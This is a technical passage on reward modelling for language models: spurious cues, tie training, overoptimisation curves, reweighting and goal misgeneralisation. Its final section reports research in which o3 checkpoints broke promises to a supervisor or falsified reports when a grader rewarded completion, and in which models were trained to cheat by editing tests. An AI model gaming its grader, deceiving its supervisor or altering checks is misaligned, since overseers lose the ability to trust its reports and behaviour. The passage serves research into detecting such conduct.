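Suppose that in every pair one answer is better and one is longer, and that both differences have size 1. Let $\mu_q$ be the share of pairs that the better answer wins minus the share it loses, let $\mu_l$ be the same for the longer answer, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between quality and length. The equation then gives

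$$w_{\text{length}} = \frac{2(\mu_l - \rho\mu_q)}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{quality}} = \frac{2(\mu_q - \rho\mu_l)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose the better answer wins 65% of the time, so $\mu_q = 0.3$, and is the longer one in 75% of pairs, so $\rho = 0.5$. If people ignore length, the longer answer wins $0.75 \times 0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.35 = 57.5\%$ of the time, so $\mu_l = 0.15$ and the weights are 0 for length and 0.6 for quality. If the longer answer instead wins 62% of the time, $\mu_l = 0.24$ and the weights are 0.24 for length and 0.48 for quality. A million more comparisons with the same proportions would produce the same weights.

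Moya and colleagues prove that a spurious cue generally gets some weight if its average difference isn't zero or if it correlates with a causal feature. The first case of the example is an exception because the two effects cancel out. The exception occurs whenever people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, based only on qualities that the reward model can represent, because a logistic regression with unlimited data then recovers the true weights. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a 2026 post by the same team, suggests that the cue gets weight even if the preference data match true quality perfectly. But in this example, $\mu_q = 1$ and $\mu_l = \rho$ again give a length weight of zero.

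Real data and training choices can upset this balance. Annotators may favour longer answers when they are tired or unsure. The reward model may recognise quality only imperfectly, so length still helps it predict which answer annotators prefer. Developers also stop training early or penalise large weights, and both spread weight over correlated features. At the first training step, the update is proportional to $\mu$, so length gains half as much weight as quality even if annotators prefer the longer answer only 57.5% of the time.

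The theory also separates two sources of error after a distribution shift. One comes from having a limited number of comparisons, $n$, and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The other is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new situation, and it doesn't depend on $n$. Moya and colleagues checked this on a small neural network, for which the linear theory holds only approximately. When they reversed the correlation between cue and quality, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. They had built a strong cue into the data, so the result shows that the effect can persist as the training set grows, but not how large it is in ordinary preference data.

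### When scale and variety can help

Kirk and Krueger started a debate in 2022 by arguing that causal confusion might persist even if developers keep training larger models on more data. The opposing view is that a large and varied dataset will contain many examples where a cue appears without quality, or quality without the cue, and that a capable model will learn from them. Either view can be right in a given case, depending on whether the added data break the correlation between the cue and quality.

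Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions under which preference data reveal causal effects:

- **No confounding.** Nothing unrecorded influences both which answers a person sees and which ones they prefer.
- **Overlap.** Every combination of relevant features occurs in the data. The comparisons of red and blue boxes failed this condition, because no large box was blue.
- **Sufficient features.** The reward model's internal features include everything that influences the judgement.

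They also assume that each recorded label is the one the person would give for that pair of answers. Assigning prompts at random keeps an unmeasured context, such as the user's goal, from biasing the average effect, but the average may still describe none of the groups well.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested confounding on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. One group of annotators wrote ordinary requests and judged helpfulness, while another tried to provoke harmful answers and judged harmlessness, so each type of prompt was judged for only one goal. The researchers added synthetic labels for the missing combinations and varied how often goal and prompt type matched. They then tested whether a model could predict, for example, which answer to a provocative prompt was more helpful.

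When the two always matched in training, as in the original dataset, all three types of reward model scored just below 55% on mismatched cases. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched cases, which supports using varied data. Changes to the network also helped. The most effective one trained an additional network to guess the annotator's goal from the reward model's internal features, and trained the reward model to make this guess fail. But no change to the network made up for a complete lack of mismatched cases in training.

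These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker ones may be enough if the data come from several environments with different correlations. Large preference datasets often combine many sources, so they may meet these weaker conditions. However, a cue that influences annotators in every source would remain, because it can't be detected from other differences between the sources.

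### What each remedy requires

The remedies below change either the data or the reward model, and they differ mainly in what the developer has to know beforehand.

| Remedy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Add the cue to rejected answers | The name of the cue |
| Train on ties | Pairs of equally good answers |
| Edit the qualities that matter | A list of those qualities |
| Separate features, using a measured cue | A measurement of the cue |
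| Separate features, using several annotators | Annotators with no cue in common |
| Separate features by compression | Nothing further, but there is no guarantee |
| Score criteria and penalise a cue | The qualities and the cue |

### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a cue. Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data and pick the "winner" of each by a coin toss. They do not change the training loss.

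Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer and the reward model scores it 2 points higher. A coin flip decides which answer is labeled better. The loss is 0.13 if the label favors the longer answer and 2.13 if it favors the shorter one, for an average of 1.13. Equal scores would give an average of 0.69. A label favoring the longer answer widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.12, and a label favoring the shorter one narrows it with a gradient of size 0.88, so training narrows the gap on average until the scores are equal and the two effects cancel. The weight on quality isn't affected directly, because the two answers don't differ in quality.

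Now add ties to the earlier example, where the longer answer won 62% of the time. The ties have the same difference in length as the ordinary pairs. If ordinary pairs make up a share $\alpha$ of the training data, the length weight becomes

$$w_{\text{length}} = \frac{2\alpha(\mu_l - \rho\mu_q)}{1-\alpha\rho^2}.$$

| Share of ties | Length weight | Quality weight | Probability of preferring a better but shorter answer |
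|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 70% | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The length weight would approach zero as the share of ties approached 100%, but the model still needs ordinary comparisons to learn to reward quality. Ties reduce the length weight more when their responses differ more in length. If the variance of the length difference is five times as large in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, a 30% share of ties reduces the length weight to at most 32% of its original value.

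Moya and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. The table shows accuracy with the correlation intact, removed and reversed.

| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
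|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so the extra data alone can't explain the difference between the last two rows. The share of ties is unclear because the post gives it as 30%, while the paper's formula implies 70%. The task was synthetic, and the researchers could calculate which hotels were equally good.

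The main difficulty with real answers is finding ties. The post suggests letting annotators mark two answers as about equal, and notes that some companies already do this but seem to discard the results. Another option is to have a language model change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and have people check the result. The developer doesn't have to name the cues, since ties weaken any cue that differs between the tied answers.

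A commenter on the post asked what happens when nobody can see true quality. Answers that merely look good may fool a hurried judge, and they fool a careful judge less often. Pairs that the careful judge rates as ties can remove cues that fool only the hurried one. The team agreed that ties can't correct an error the careful judge also makes.

Ties also have an advantage over pairs in which the answer with the cue always loses, like those that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. If a reward model is already indifferent to flattery, another pair in which the flattering answer loses still pushes it towards disliking flattery, while a tie has no effect on average. The overcorrection for lists and flattery is consistent with this, though Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't compare their method with ties.

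### Choosing the most useful ties

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, look for a small set of ties that removes most of the cue's influence. First they train a model on ordinary comparisons and let it score both answers in each candidate tie. If the scores differ by $m$ and the cue differs by $d$, the average gradient from the tie is proportional to

$$\tanh(m/2)\, d.$$

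A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score, so the simplest rule is to choose the ties with the largest difference in score. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how cues vary, this is the best rule that uses only the scores. A rule that takes more computation also estimates how each tie would affect the rest of the model, but in the experiments it did no better on average.

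| Task with the correlation reversed | 500 random ties | 500 ties chosen by score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Choosing the safe answer despite misleading emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, training on 300 selected ties worked better than training on 750 random ones. In both tasks, a program could change the cue without changing what made one option better. With ordinary answers, selecting pairs that have a large difference in score may be risky, because the difference can mean either that the reward model is relying on a cue or that the rewrite damaged the answer and the model scored it lower for that reason. Random labels on the second kind of pair would teach the model to ignore a real loss of quality, so selected ties need a closer quality check than random ones. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to construct reliable ties and how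 many to use.

### Editing the qualities that matter

It may be easier to list what makes an answer good than to list every possible cue. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take this approach with a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists the qualities relevant to a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the winner of a new comparison.
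3. The method also pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. A baseline reward model filters the new pairs, keeping those it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The final reward model trains on the original and the remaining new pairs.

The unrelated question makes both answers useless. If someone asks about tax law and gets two answers about exercise, neither helps, even if one is longer or clearer. The reward model should therefore score them equally, so the developer gets a tie without having to find two equally good answers.

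The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley-Terry reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

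Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety. It does worse than RRM on difficult chat, where misleading style is a common problem, although it beat RRM there with the smaller Gemma-2-2B but not with Qwen2.5-7B. Srivastava and colleagues also tested prompts and answers altered in ways that kept their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 such changes.

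Every version with neutral pairs was more robust than the version with edits only. Neutral pairs that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. Pairs in which the language model rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content worked best on the test with altered text. Srivastava and colleagues also tried simple paraphrases, but found that changing the style can accidentally change the content.

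In a simplified case, the number of edited pairs needed provably depends mainly on how many qualities matter and only logarithmically on how many cues exist. This resembles the results for sparse weights. The proof assumes that changing a quality never changes a cue, but in practice making an explanation clearer often makes it longer. The unrelated questions should counteract this, but they only test irrelevant answers. A reward model could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic and still reward it otherwise.

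Crome also relies on a language model to list the right qualities. It still beat RRM when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash in this role. But if the list omits a quality that people care about, no edit will train the reward model to give it weight, and the ties may train the reward model to give it less.

### Separating causes from cues inside the reward model

Other methods leave the comparisons as they are and change what the reward model can use. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one called CARD, which compresses each text into two groups of variables. The reward model uses only one group, which must be statistically independent of a measured cue, such as length or the presence of a flattering phrase. Ng and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this group recovers all the information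 in the text's underlying variables that are independent of the cue, provided that changes in the cue affect the remaining variables strongly enough.

In one test, the training data often had the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of correct answers. When the frequency of this pairing changed at test time, CARD's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for a random one. In a second test, where product reviews that mentioned colour were always positive in training, CARD's worst accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model and 49% for the random one. CARD avoided the ordinary model's fall below random, but its accuracy was still low, and it used BERT and GPT-2, small language models from 2018 and 2019.

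Independence can also be too strict a requirement. If thorough answers tend to be longer, a method that keeps only what is independent of length has to discard some information about thoroughness.

Ng and colleagues have a second theorem for cases where nobody has measured the cue. The method uses several annotators and keeps only the variables that influence all of them. If one annotator likes long answers and another likes lists, but both care about accuracy, only accuracy remains. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear, that every annotator cares about every real quality, and that no cue influences all of them. If a cue did influence all of them, the method would treat it as a real quality. The experiments didn't test this method.

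*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, which also splits the internal representation into two parts but needs neither a measured cue nor several annotators. The reward depends only on the first part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the second part, while the reward model is trained to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still reconstruct the original representation, so that no information is lost.

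One test of CausalRM put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data where the phrase no longer predicted the choice, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while the loss for CausalRM was only 1.7 points. CausalRM also improved accuracy on ordinary comparisons, from 70.6% to 72.3% for dialogue and from 67.9% to 70.1% for mathematics.

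It isn't obvious why this works, because the training objective doesn't distinguish causes from cues. The phrase predicts people's choices in training, so including it in the first part lowers the loss, and the second network pushes anything predictive out of the second part. The limit on information may explain much of the benefit. InfoRM, an earlier method with such a limit but no second part, lost 4.0 points in the same test. The limit would remove a cue that adds little to the prediction, but it could keep a simple, strong cue and drop a quality that is harder to represent. Without a measured cue or a guarantee, a developer would still have to test the finished reward model with rewritten answers.

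### Scoring named criteria

A developer who can name both the qualities and the cue could write the reward as a rubric, with separate scores for each criterion and a deduction for the cue:

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k - \lambda f.$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for criterion $k$, $f$ measures a spurious cue such as flattery, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The advantage is that a reviewer can check each part of the reward, such as 4 points for accuracy, 3 for clarity and a deduction of 2 for flattery, which isn't possible with a single score from a network.

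A rubric that penalizes flattery could still reward it through the scores for accuracy and clarity. A language model usually assigns these scores, and the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers much more often than people did. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ also has no natural upper limit, and if it is too high, the policy may learn to contradict users who are right, since agreeing with a correct user can look like flattery. Developers should therefore test such a rubric both on pairs where the user is right and on pairs where the user is wrong.

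### When length is part of quality

All these remedies require the developer to distinguish spurious cues from qualities that make a response better, but length is sometimes both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose best level depends on the task. A summary should be shorter than a story. Length can also correlate with a real quality without itself improving the response, since complete answers often need more words.

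Ties handle the second case well. A longer answer ties with a shorter one only if the extra text is padding, because useful information would make the longer answer better. The reward model can therefore learn to ignore padding and still reward completeness. A length penalty would lower the score whether the extra text was padding or useful information.

Pooling different tasks can hide a real preference. Suppose people prefer 100 words to 300 in a summary and 300 to 100 in a story, and the data contain equally many of each. Overall, the longer answer wins half the time, as it would if length didn't matter. A developer who treated length as a spurious cue, and added pairs of long and short answers labeled as ties for both tasks, would teach the reward model to ignore something people care about. Developers can avoid this by looking at each task separately and letting the effect of length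 depend on the prompt.

The rewriting test can show which case applies. For each type of task, people compare answers that differ only in length, and the developer removes the effect of length only where people are indifferent. This takes many judgements. With 100 pairs, the number that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for each cue, the measured preference has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true preference between 40% and 60%. A developer who wants that precision for ten types of task needs 1,000 pairs, or 3,000 judgements if three people compare each pair.

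## Optimising a policy against a fixed reward model

A reward model that passes all these tests still makes some errors, and optimising a policy against it makes those errors more common. The reward model was trained on comparisons of answers from the starting policy. Each policy update raises the probability of answers that score highly, whether they are good or overrated. After enough updates, the policy mostly writes answers of a kind that nobody has judged. Training itself therefore causes a distribution shift, even if users keep asking the same questions.

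### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest learned reward.

Suppose the true rewards of the answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent random error with the same distribution. True reward and error then contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any high score is error. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 has an average score of 3.55 but an average true reward of 1.77, which is still better than the mean of 0.

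Suppose the reward model also has a rare flaw. It gives one answer in 1,000 a score of 10, far above all other answers, although the true reward of such an answer is −2. The chance that the candidates include at least one such answer is 1% for $n = 10$, 10% for $n = 100$ and 63% for $n = 1{,}000$.

| $n$ | KL divergence | Learned reward, random errors only | True reward, random errors only | True reward, with the rare flaw |
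|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

When the reward model has the flaw, choosing its highest-scoring answer from 1,000 is worse than taking the first one. The flaw barely lowers held-out accuracy, because only 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed answer. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

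### The curves of 2022 and what changed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. Its scores served as the true reward and it labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

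$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is about 7.4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

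The two coefficients roughly match the two kinds of error in the example. Gao and colleagues attribute part of $\alpha$ to random errors, which waste some of the optimisation but never make the true reward fall. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to failures outside the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may favour length without limit, even where extra length no longer helps. Causal confusion can contribute to both coefficients. If informative answers merely tend to be long, selecting for length at first produces longer answers that are no better, which looks like random error.

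Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to have the same effect, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

These formulas are now more of a starting point than a current guide. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

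Gao and colleagues also found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the chance that a judged answer is relevant to a new prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%. The KL limit should grow with $\log M$, so the same increase justifies raising it by about 7 nats. A larger limit exposes the policy to errors with no further gain.

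In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels, and the researchers recorded the best true reward that best-of-n achieved. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, one in $\log M$ 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ 57.1%. The returns therefore clearly diminish, but the first two fits are too close to tell which curve is right for this model. The theory treats the reward of every answer as independent of all others, so a comparison gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models generalise between answers, which makes them useful but is also how they acquire spurious cues. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers from the starting policy and did not train a new one.

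### Why unlimited data from the starting policy may not be enough

More comparisons reduce random error, but Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an error that remains however many comparisons are collected. It occurs when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches people's judgements everywhere. The parameters that best fit the training data then differ from those that best fit new answers, as in Moya and colleagues' analysis. Here, the new answers arise because training changes the policy.

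In a small example, answers have 100, 200 or 300 words, with true rewards of 0, 2 and 0. The reward model can only multiply length by a single weight, so it cannot score the middle length highest. The starting policy writes the three lengths 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. After optimisation, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Lengths compared | Share of pairs at the start | Share after optimisation | Ratio |
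|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words | 0.36 | 0.06 | 1/6 |
| 100 and 300 words | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 200 and 300 words | 0.06 | 0.36 | 6 |

The remaining pairs have equal lengths and don't affect the weight. With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, the Bradley-Terry loss gives a weight of +0.54 per 100 words, because most pairs show that 200 words beat 100. The best weight for the optimised policy's answers is −0.54. The reward model therefore keeps rewarding longer answers even though people would now mostly prefer shorter ones. If it could give each length its own score, unlimited data from either policy would recover the true rewards and the shift would do no harm.

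The estimate is statistically inconsistent, meaning it doesn't approach the best value for the current policy as the amount of data grows. As a result, the direction of the policy's updates is generally wrong too.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The last column of the table suggests a remedy. If each comparison of 200 and 300 words counts six times and each comparison of 100 and 200 words counts one sixth, the old data have the same composition as the new policy's answers, and training gives −0.54. This is importance weighting. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the weight is

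$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

A developer can calculate it because a language model assigns a probability to every answer. Ackermann and colleagues build a training procedure on it:

1. Train a reward model on the original comparisons, and optimise the policy against it.
2. Calculate the weight of each original comparison under the current policy.
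3. Retrain the reward model with these weights.
4. Continue optimising the policy, now with the KL penalty measured from its current state, and repeat from step 2.

The procedure needs no new answers or labels, unlike collecting fresh judgements of the policy's behaviour. In a two-dimensional toy problem, three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary training stalled.

Weighting increases variance because a few comparisons dominate. In the length example, 540 comparisons of unequal lengths are only as informative as about 127 equally weighted ones. The problem is much worse for real answers, because the ratio is a product over every token (a word or word fragment) in the answer. If a policy has become 10% more likely to choose each token of a 106-token answer, the answer's ratio is about 24,000. For a pair of such answers, it is about 600 million. The error bound that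 Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so a weight limit of 10 requires 100 times as many comparisons as a limit of 1 to reach the same bound.

They reduce the variance by flattening the weights. In the language-model experiments, the weight of a pair with probability $p_{\text{start}}$ under the starting policy and $p_{\text{now}}$ under the current one was

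$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{0.9\,p_{\text{start}} + 0.1\,p_{\text{now}}}\right)^{0.001}.$$

This brings back some of the bias that the weights should remove. It also makes the weights nearly equal. A pair that has become a billion times more likely gets a weight of 1.002, and one that has become a billion times less likely gets 0.98.

The results were still good. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a large reward model, used in place of people, preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. Ordinary training used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in every row but the fourth, where it used a variant called GRPO.

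| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Direct preference optimisation | With reweighting, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 43.7 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 76.1 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 64.8 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 70.3 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

Only the first row averages several training runs. The improvement also appeared, at 70.4% compared with 57.0%, when GPT-4.1 nano, a small general-purpose model, supplied both the labels and the final judgements. In one timing test, the whole procedure took 653 minutes instead of 549.

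It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate run on summaries, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%. Measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy, with the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. So about two thirds of the gain came without any reweighting. The ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, a comparison that matters because the weights used were nearly equal. The theoretical argument for reweighting seems sound to the extent that the old data contain the relevant answers, but these experiments are weak evidence for it.

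### Choosing a safeguard

Reweighting is one of four ways to limit the damage from a fixed reward model.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Moving to answers far from the judged ones | People's ratings fall while the divergence is still small, or hardly improve at all |
| Early stopping | Continuing past the peak | People already prefer an earlier version of the policy |
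| Ensemble or pessimism | Errors on which reward models differ | All the models give a high score to answers that people reject |
| Reweighting | A reward model fitted to outdated answers | A few comparisons carry most of the weight, or the weights are almost equal |

**KL penalty.** With a penalty of $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the learned reward. In the earlier example with the rare flaw, flawed answers would make up 1% of the output at $\beta = 4$, 10% at $\beta = 2$ and 89% at $\beta = 1$. A modest reduction in the penalty can thus make a rare error the usual output. The safe value depends on how much the reward model overrates its worst cases, which nobody knows in advance. Best-of-n is less sensitive to the size of these errors because it uses only the ranking of the scores, so a flawed answer that scores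 100 does no more harm than one that scores 10 if the ranking is the same.

The KL divergence also counts harmless changes of wording, while a small, well-targeted change can matter a great deal. Tien and colleagues' failed penalty had the further problem of relying on an estimate of the divergence. For language models, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, and that it widened the gap between learned and true reward. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Ackermann and colleagues improved ordinary training by tuning the penalty, but their own method still did better.

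Early stopping needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors. If an AI judge and the reward model both overrate flattery, the judge's ratings may keep rising with the learned reward even after quality starts to fall. Human ratings avoid this but are noisy. With 400 comparisons and a win rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a developer can easily miss a small decline. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A developer could therefore locate the peak with a small policy first, although two sizes are little evidence for a general rule. Early stopping also doesn't undo any reliance on spurious cues that the policy has already learned.

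A developer can train several reward models and score the policy pessimistically, either by using their lowest score or by subtracting a penalty where they disagree. The models often extrapolate differently in regions without data, so pessimism keeps the policy away from those regions. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced overoptimisation, and a proof that a pessimistic reward can succeed where the ordinary estimate fails, provided that the comparisons cover the behaviour of a good policy. But models trained on the same comparisons may share a spurious cue, and their agreement would then look like certainty. Ackermann and colleagues point out that ensembles address the reward model's inaccuracy but don't correct the distribution shift, so they can be combined with a method that does.

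Reweighting can't remove such a cue either if no comparison separates it from the cause, as with the red and blue boxes. Language models assign every answer a positive probability, as the theory requires, but a finite dataset may contain no example of the new behaviour. A developer can check this by calculating how many equally weighted comparisons the weighted data are equivalent to, as in the length example. When that number is small, only new judgements will help.

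### A correct reward and a wrong goal

All four safeguards address errors in the reward, but a policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Agents received 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

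Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different goal. Running right was a spurious cue for the coin, as colour was for size, but here the policy relied on the cue and the reward did not. To check what the agent was pursuing, they made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was moving right and not towards the wall.

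The success rate alone can hide this fault. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent still collected 59.13% of coins that were not at the end. A baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random collected 55.50% by running into them.

A developer can check whether the policy or the reward model is at fault by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. The CoinRun agent gets a low reward when it misses the coin, so the policy is at fault. The spinning arm in Reacher got a high learned reward, so the reward model was at fault. A system trained on human feedback can have both faults, and improving the reward model would fix only one of them.

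In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both changes break the correlation between the coin and the end of the level, but the developer has to know which correlation to break.

It is hard to predict which cue a policy will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In similar mazes, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

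Brown and Young also trained agents on two goals in succession. After training on the second goal, agents still valued features of the first, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agent valued it more and learned less about the new goal's shape. The order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences. These were small networks in simple mazes, but language models also go through several stages of training, and a cue learned in an early stage might persist through a later one that no longer rewards relying on it.

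### Following the grader instead of the developer

One wrong goal a language model could learn is to score well with the grader, the program or model that evaluates its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Normally this is invisible, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

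The experiment is an intervention on the model's beliefs. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain feature $f$ while the developer wants the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f).$$

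A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two preferences must conflict because, in early tests that changed only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers put the information in training documents because models may disbelieve it in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

The researchers began with coding style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. They applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew during the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results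 were mixed on two of the four main tests.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

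| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. So the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Such a model could do well on a safety test by inferring what the test rewards, and behave differently where it expects no grading.

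The researchers validated the measure by training models to please a known party and checking whether the measure identified that party. It did in most cases, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one style feature, cheating raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

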